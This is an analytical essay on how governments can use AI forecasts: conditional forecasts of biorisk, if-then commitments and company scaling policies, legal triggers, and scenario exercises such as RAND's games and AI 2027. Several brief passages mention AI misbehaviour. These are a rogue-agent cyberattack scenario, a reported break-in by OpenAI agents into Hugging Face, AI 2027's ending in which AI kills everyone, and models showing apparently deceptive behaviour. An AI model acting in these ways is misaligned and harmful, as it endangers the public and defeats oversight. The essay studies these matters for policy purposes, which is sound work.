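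Some evidence suggests that people would handle this format better than a full set of probabilities. Only 18% of the Paris policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to adjust the rest. Bosetti and colleagues note that people usually avoid this problem when there are only two possible outcomes. This format has only two, "before the deadline" and "after it, or never". The students who salted roads also did better when their forecast included the risk they had to guard against.

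Narayanan and Kapoor could object that if the original forecast is little more than a guess, a probability calculated from it is no better. That is true, but the median is calculated from the same guess, and a briefing that gives only the median leaves out more of the forecast. A careful official would repeat the calculation with one of the earliest credible forecasts and one of the latest. If the institute is worth starting now under both forecasts, the official doesn't need to know which forecaster is right. If the answers differ, the disagreement about timelines affects the decision.

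## Conditional forecasts and if-then commitments

An official may know the chance that a measure will be ready in time without knowing whether it would work. That chance also depends on a disputed date. Two kinds of conditional statement are meant to address these problems. A conditional forecast estimates what will follow if a stated event or policy occurs, such as the risk of an epidemic if the law requires DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if an AI model shows a stated capability.

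Conditional forecasts and if-then commitments may both avoid disputes over dates. Someone who expects a dangerous capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can still agree on how much harm it would cause and what a company should do when it appears.

### Forecasts of what a policy would change

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment levels or diplomatic strategies, because a probability alone does not show what effect an action would have.

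The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with biological risk. In the Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The table shows the median expert's answers.

| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
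|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and block "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

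The last two rows are more useful to an official than the 0.3%, because they suggest that two specific policies would remove most of the added risk. The individual figures are rough. It is odd that the forecast risk rises more if there is a good test score than if half of all non-experts can make influenza.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Their conditional forecast did not depend on getting the date right, and it became relevant years earlier than they expected.

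It is less clear that the conditional forecast was right. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 other forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists, and asked them about a similar outbreak in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, although the earlier experts had expected a fivefold increase, to 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the groups differed and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Still, an official who had planned for a 1.5% risk would want to know why the later forecast was no higher than the baseline.

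### Why a conditional forecast may not measure a policy's effect

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because a policy's adoption is also evidence about the circumstances that led to it. Parliaments are more likely to pass strict AI laws after something has gone wrong. A forecaster who learns that such a law has passed will therefore think the danger is probably greater, even if the law reduces it.

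Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming incident next year, after which parliament decides whether to pass a licensing law.

| | Incident (20%) | No incident (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a later catastrophe with the law | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a later catastrophe without it | 10% | 1% |

The law halves the risk in both columns. But the chance of a catastrophe is 3.5% if the law passes and about 1.5% if it does not, so an official who compared the two forecasts would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk. The law looks harmful because two-thirds of the cases in which it passes follow an incident. If parliament passed it whether or not there was an incident, the risk would be 1.4%, compared with 2.8% if parliament never passed it.

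Statisticians write the first kind as P(A|B), the chance of A when someone observes B, and the second as P(A|do(B)), the chance of A when someone brings B about. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, applies the distinction to "futarchy", the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with conditional prediction markets. In such a market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the policy is not adopted. Dynomight's example is a market on whether there will be a nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order itself might cause a war, but it would also suggest that Trump was in a mood to take other risks, and the price would reflect both.

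Letting the market make the decision does not remove the problem. The blogger Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a bet on coin B, because if somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. When another blogger, Bolton Bailey, ran the experiment with real traders, they bid B well above A.

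Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before the decision is made. He would let people with inside knowledge trade, and would announce the time of the decision just beforehand so that no new information can come out between the final prices and the decision. Making the decision at random would also avoid the bias, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a random rule sometimes selects an option that the forecasters expect to be worse.

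Hanson's remedy suits a decision that a minister makes on a fixed day, but it suits a bill less well because legislatures debate for months while news keeps arriving. No parliament will decide at random whether to pass a licensing law, either. But an agency could choose at random which companies to inspect first and learn something about inspections from the results.

Surveys can address this more easily by specifying the circumstances in the question. The biology survey partly did this by stating what AI could do and then asking how safeguards would change the risk. Some participants may still have imagined that a world with those safeguards would be more careful in other ways too.

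The same institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is harder to interpret. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. But a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, which could explain part of the difference. So the institute claims only to "partially identify" the added risk from speed, and the figures do not show how much a government would reduce the danger by slowing AI down.

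### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop if-then commitments in 2023 with the evaluation organisation METR and described them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thought they could appeal to both sides of the debate over timelines. People who expect dangerous models soon would expect the commitments to bring important safeguards soon, while people who doubt that such models will ever exist would expect them to require little more than some testing.

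Karnofsky's main example begins with a capability he calls a tripwire, a model's ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

The developer then needs a test for that capability and safeguards against its misuse. The safeguards must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice from the released model, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the weights. If the developer cannot meet these conditions, it must not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

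The test is the hardest part to get right. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to make a real weapon with and without the model's help, but that would be far too dangerous. The nearest substitute so far is the trial that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete harmless laboratory tasks similar to those involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet.

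About nine people succeeded in all, so the trial cannot rule out that the models helped somewhat, and it does not cover later models. Still, a tripwire based on the virology test would have been crossed by April 2025, while one based on the laboratory trial would not have been crossed that summer. A company that chooses its own test can therefore strongly influence when its commitment takes effect.

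Karnofsky thinks easy tests are useful mainly for showing that a model is far from the tripwire, since a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to give good advice on weapons. Once a model passes, the developer needs a harder test. Results can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers, or understate it if the model would do much better with different prompts or additional tools.

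### Setting the trigger below the danger level

Because safeguards take time to build, Karnofsky recommends that the company leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The size of the buffer depends on how long the safeguard takes to build and how quickly models improve.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and a company's best score rises 3 points a month. The company tests its models every three months and needs nine months to secure their weights. In the worst case, a model passes the score that triggers this security work just after a test, and the weights are not secure until twelve months later. The best score rises 36 points in that time, so the trigger can be no higher than 44.

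If the company's best model scores 45 in January, the company has to start the security work at once. If it secures the weights by October, when the score is about 72, it has a small margin. If the work takes until the following January, the score will have reached 81 and the safeguard will be only just complete. If the work takes any longer, the company must hold back its newest model.

If progress speeds up to 6 points a month, a model that passes 44 becomes dangerous after only six months, which could be six months before the weights are secure. To avoid that, the company would have needed to set the trigger at 8.

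An if-then commitment therefore still requires a forecast, but of how quickly a model could go from the trigger to the danger level instead of when AI will become dangerous. That is usually easier to predict, because it concerns months instead of decades and recent trends are some guide. But forecasters also disagree about whether progress will accelerate, and someone who expects a sudden jump may want a trigger that today's models have already passed.

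A promise to pause protects against mistakes in this forecast. If models improve faster than expected, the company can pause until the safeguard is ready. Without that promise, protection against such mistakes depends on the buffer being large enough.

### Company thresholds in practice

Anthropic made such a promise in its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, which required certain safeguards at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026.

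In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world might end up less safe. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to GovAI, the company did not weaken any existing safeguard, but it turned some of the more demanding future ones, including a high standard of protection against the theft of model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

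Anthropic's argument has some merit, but competitors were already racing when it made the original promise. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that companies include an escape clause from the start, letting them abandon the commitment if a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. With such a clause, outsiders at least know in advance when the promise will stop applying.

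Karnofsky, who was working at Anthropic by 2026, defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that one of his original goals had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this did not require ironclad commitments because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing enough. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was replacing hard commitments with its own judgement, but credited it for saying so openly.

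Embarrassment may still motivate a company's security team to work faster, but it is a much weaker protection for a government that has decided not to legislate because companies have promised to stop.

OpenAI's early thresholds were less firm than their wording suggested. Its early Preparedness Framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this framework with one that requires safeguards for a model with critical capabilities during development as well as before release.

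Karnofsky read the critical level in OpenAI's early framework as a trigger for pausing development. But the limits applied to a model's rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could have kept developing a model with critical capabilities if it judged that its safeguards had lowered the rating to high.

OpenAI wrote the thresholds itself, and Karnofsky noted in 2024 that outsiders had little oversight of such voluntary policies. A government that expected the "critical" threshold to guarantee a halt would therefore have been relying on OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards.

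*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, makes a broader argument based on commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met the conditions in all of them, and therefore calls for a pause now. Companies never made those commitments, and "what looked like deceptive behaviour" is too vague to serve as a test. But the exercise is a useful check on whether people keep raising the threshold for danger as models approach it.

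### Triggers in law

Sarma and colleagues are cautious about tripwires for a similar reason. AI has passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and quickly gained a mass audience, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute a threshold's importance when AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They recommend using tripwires to prompt a policy review instead of a fixed response. For example, governments might revisit their assumptions once AI automates more than half of AI research.

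Supporters of tripwires can reply that none of those milestones had any legal consequences. A company can rewrite its own policy after passing a voluntary threshold, but if it passes a legal one, it has to comply or face a penalty. The history that Sarma and colleagues describe is therefore good evidence that milestones alone do not prompt governments to act, but weak evidence about what a law already in force would do.

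How much a legal trigger binds a company depends on who writes it. In 2024, Transformer described three options. Companies could make voluntary commitments, governments could force companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. It favoured the second, the approach taken in California's vetoed bill SB 1047, because nobody yet knew enough about dangerous capabilities to write specific triggers into law.

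California's later law, SB 53, also takes the second approach. The largest developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and the state can seek penalties if a company does not follow it. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore make a promise to pause enforceable only until the company withdrew it.

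The EU's AI Act comes closer to a government-written trigger. It places additional duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced existing models, so the standard rises as models improve. It therefore identifies the leading models well but is a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that spring, some forecasters saw this power as the earliest plausible route to a government restriction on a new model. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

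Governments can also act without a preset trigger. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. Governments can evidently use existing powers quickly, but a company cannot prepare safeguards for a rule it learns about on the day it takes effect, and nothing obliges the government to act the next time.

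Where no suitable power exists, the buffer must also include the time needed to pass a law. Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed a tripwire. In the example above, 24 months at the slower pace adds 72 points to the 36 that the company already needed, and no score on the test is low enough to give that much warning. A legislature that wants to respond to a capability in time has to pass a law beforehand that takes effect only if the capability appears. If it never appears, most of the cost is testing.

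*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The law would then apply without a regulator first having to decide whether each new model had crossed a threshold. This would work well for duties that a company can carry out all the time, such as reporting and security. But a rule about when to withhold a model would still have to describe what makes the model dangerous.

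In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes using conditional forecasts to trigger regulation. An outside body would build AI forecasting systems with access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within one, three, six or twelve months if a company deployed its model. A high estimate would trigger regulation before any test had revealed a dangerous capability. This could give more warning than a test score, leaving more time to build safeguards.

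The causal trap applies here too, because a company is more likely to deploy a model after reassuring results. A forecast that assumes deployment may also assume those results, and so underestimate the risk from a model that the company is about to release carelessly. The regulator would have to ask what would happen if the company released the model as it stands. It would also have to justify its decision to the company, which can rerun a test it disputes but has no comparable way to check a forecast that its model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster.

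## Scenarios as a basis for preparation

A regulator that acts on a forecast has to defend the numerical estimate behind it. Scenario planners try to avoid this by preparing for several futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They choose plausible futures that would have serious consequences, work out what the government would need to do in each, and keep the measures that would help in several of them.

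Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in this way, and compare the task to defence planning. Military planners may disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan, but "they do not wait for consensus on those probabilities" before preparing a response. The planners look for cases that are plausible, would do great damage and have no adequate plan. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for the hardest cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

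The comparison supports contingency plans better than it supports restrictions. A plan for defending Taiwan places little burden on the public until a war begins, whereas a ban on releasing a model imposes burdens from the first day. Planners must also estimate probabilities when money is short. A defence ministry that buys submarines instead of tanks is judging, at least roughly, which war it is more likely to fight.

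Planners can also choose too narrow a set of futures. Sarma and colleagues think another "AI winter", a long period of little progress, is plausible, but they do not develop that case in detail. A government that relied on their review alone would test its plans mostly against futures in which AI keeps improving.

### The paths to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a stall among the four paths it describes for AI up to 2030. The paths come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) combines published research, trends in test results and interviews with nine experts.

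| Path | AI in 2030 | Rule for the length of software tasks | Result by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Stops at double the 2025 level | 52 minutes | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
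| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with high-level direction | Doubles every seven months | About 135 hours | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The results in the fourth column come from applying each rule from a starting point of 26 minutes, the length of task that GPT-5 could complete 80% of the time in August 2025. Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative, and small changes to the rules can shift the dates by years. The fastest path assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It would reach its end point in 2027 if that figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

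Progress has already exceeded these figures. By May 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about three hours, while even the accelerating path implied only about one hour. The comparison is rough, because METR sometimes revises its measurements and software is only one of the seven kinds of task that Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than they described. A government that plans with scenarios therefore has to update them, as it would a forecast.

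Hobbs and colleagues thought the future was too uncertain to assign probabilities to the paths. But they asked the experts what they expected, and the answers matched the two middle paths. The experts still considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and for some, that range included superintelligence by 2030. The Safety Report's description of the four paths omits what the experts expected, so a reader could easily assume all four are equally likely.

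*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five futures that differ in more than the speed of AI progress. For the first version, in 2023, officials and experts chose five major uncertainties, such as how widely people would use AI and whether countries would cooperate. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The 2026 version adds a sixth uncertainty, about how many jobs AI will displace.

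This method shows that slow progress need not mean low risk. AI progress slows in two of the British scenarios. In one, security measures contain most of the harm, but in the other, capable open models spread widely and security measures lag behind. An official who expects AGI in 2060 would still need a plan for the second of these scenarios. Progress doesn't stop in any of the British scenarios, because the Government Office for Science concluded that AI capabilities will keep increasing. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, another set of five scenarios for testing policies, ranges from a new AI winter to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

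### RAND's crisis exercises

Players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have to recommend a response to a scenario, whereas someone who only reads a scenario can agree that it is plausible without deciding anything. For two hours, the players act as the US president's senior national security officials and face a crisis that is also a sign of more powerful AI to come. Staff present the options, someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players advise the president. RAND's Rich Girven reported that his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

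*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. The players first learn from intelligence reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

The dispute over timelines persisted in the exercise, because the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety than about China were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

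But the players also emphasised some needs that did not depend on who was right about AGI. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI for itself, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build AI. Scenario planners hope to find measures like these, but the conclusions were fairly predictable, because the game involved a company making a technical claim that the players could not check.

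*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another exercise, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. The scenario looks less far-fetched now than it did at first, because nine months after the paper was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The real attack was far smaller, and it is unknown whether playing the game helped anyone respond better.

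The results are easier to use when they end in a list officials can check against what they already have. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific capabilities, such as early-warning systems for biological threats, and "playbooks" for using them. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a one-day scenario exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

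### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, tells a single story in great detail. In it, companies automate programming and then AI research, and AI systems build ever more capable successors. The story then splits into two endings, in one of which AI has killed everyone by mid-2030. Appendices give numerical forecasts of how soon AI might reach each stage.

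A detailed story can reach people who would never read a probability table, but officials can find a scenario memorable without planning for it. JD Vance, the US vice president, reportedly read "AI 2027" and later urged Pope Leo XIV to provide international leadership on AI. But the administration he serves in later challenged state AI laws in court, and two of its advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

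The story's authors explained in a footnote that it showed "something like our mode", meaning the most likely timing, and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The authors then moved their dates later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top human experts as 2031 when the story appeared, 2033 that July and 2035 by November. The July date changed partly because the authors had corrected their timelines model. The blogger titotal had shown that part of that model predicted superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable current AI systems were. This serious criticism of the forecast did not depend on whether any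 predicted date had passed.

Press reports in January 2026 were less careful. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the new dates with 2027, although it quoted Kokotajlo's reply that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called the 2027 prediction too optimistic, but noted that it had never been a certainty. Even Sarma and colleagues give Kokotajlo's earlier date as about 2027. The scenario's title is partly to blame because it includes the year.

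Within months the team began moving its dates earlier again, first in the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues and then more sharply in November. Between those updates, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027". At that pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028.

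These revisions showed only that progress was somewhat slower than in "AI 2027". They could not confirm or refute a story about 2027 before that year arrived. An official who had treated the story as a prediction would have had to change plans with each revision, but one who had used it to ask what the government would do if a company automated its own research could have kept working on the answer.

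### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that any specific claim about an AI system's exact goals was unlikely to be right.

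Even professional forecasters often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked some forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

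Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, found that imagining scenarios can also make them seem more likely than they are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to think through different futures for countries such as Canada. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The most flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could imagine a way for almost anything to happen.

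A planner can reduce the problem by comparing contrasting scenarios and checking that their probabilities add up to no more than 100%. Considering several scenarios can also make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker (1993), who studied business strategy, found that students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. This is usually an improvement, since people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

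There is less evidence on whether scenarios lead to better decisions. The best-known success comes from the oil company Shell, whose planners had warned its managers of a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. But this is one company's experience, and people retell it partly because it turned out well. For AI, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which players explore possible AI futures. They believe the game taught players about the dangers of AI races and the need for international cooperation. But they ran the games themselves, and their judgement is weak evidence that players later made better decisions.

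Governments can also run a good exercise and then fail to act on it. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for one. By June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully acted on fewer than half of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons. The public inquiry later found that the country had also prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, because its plans focused on influenza. A government that prepared only for the events of "AI 2027" could make the same mistake.

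### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Climate researchers have argued since at least 2001 about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The IPCC had published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 without saying which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature* that officials would have to guess the probabilities themselves, and would do so less well than experts. He showed that the calculated chance of dangerous warming depended heavily on which scenarios a reader treated as equally likely.

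Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can often estimate probabilities by repeating an experiment, but that this is impossible for emissions over the twenty-first century, which also depend on choices people have yet to make. They thought attaching probabilities to the scenarios would suggest more knowledge than anyone had.

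Schneider's worry proved justified. Many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions, "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of doing nothing more. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. Other researchers defended using it to study the near future, because total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to its path. A published probability might have prevented the misreading, but one from 2011 could have gone out of date as solar power became unexpectedly cheap.

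Someone who agrees with Schneider would want the OECD to publish the experts' probabilities for its four paths, even if they are rough, because a minister might otherwise give each path a 25% chance. Reports can also imply probabilities without stating them. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as outside the scope of its report, but still says that a few companies are "expected" to continue dominating advanced AI.

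Someone who agreed with Grübler and Nakicenovic would reply that AI's path depends partly on what governments do. If a minister asks how likely rapid progress is, the answer depends on whether the minister plans to restrict it. The Government Office for Science partly solves this problem by assuming that the British government takes no new action, so that officials can test different policies against the same futures. Forecasters could make the same assumption when they give probabilities. Their figures would still be uncertain, but they would not have to predict the decision that the figures are supposed to inform.

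### Four measures tested against three paths

The numbers in this example are invented. Each shows a measure's benefits minus its costs if AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Measure | Slows | Continues | Takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government team that tests advanced models | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| Retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| Licences for training large models | −9 | +2 | +30 |
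| A five-year ban on new AI rules | +3 | −4 | −30 |

Only the testing team works in all three scenarios. Retraining fails if AI advances rapidly, because AI may do the new jobs before workers have learned them. Licences fail if progress slows, because companies then pay for protection that nobody needs. The ban on new rules saves companies money if progress slows, but prevents the government from responding if it doesn't.

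A government that adopted only the testing team would give up the largest benefit in the table. If the slow and continuing paths are equally likely, licences are worth adopting whenever the chance of a take-off is above about 10%. The ban on new rules is worthwhile only if the chance of a slowdown is at least 57%, or higher if a take-off is possible. The scenarios show that the government can adopt the testing team without agreeing on probabilities, but it needs at least a rough estimate to decide about licences.

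Legislators could also redesign the measures that fail. For example, making the licensing law take effect only when AI systems reach a specified capability would avoid most of the law's cost if progress slows. They could replace some of the retraining with payments to people whose jobs disappear, which would still be useful if AI advanced rapidly.
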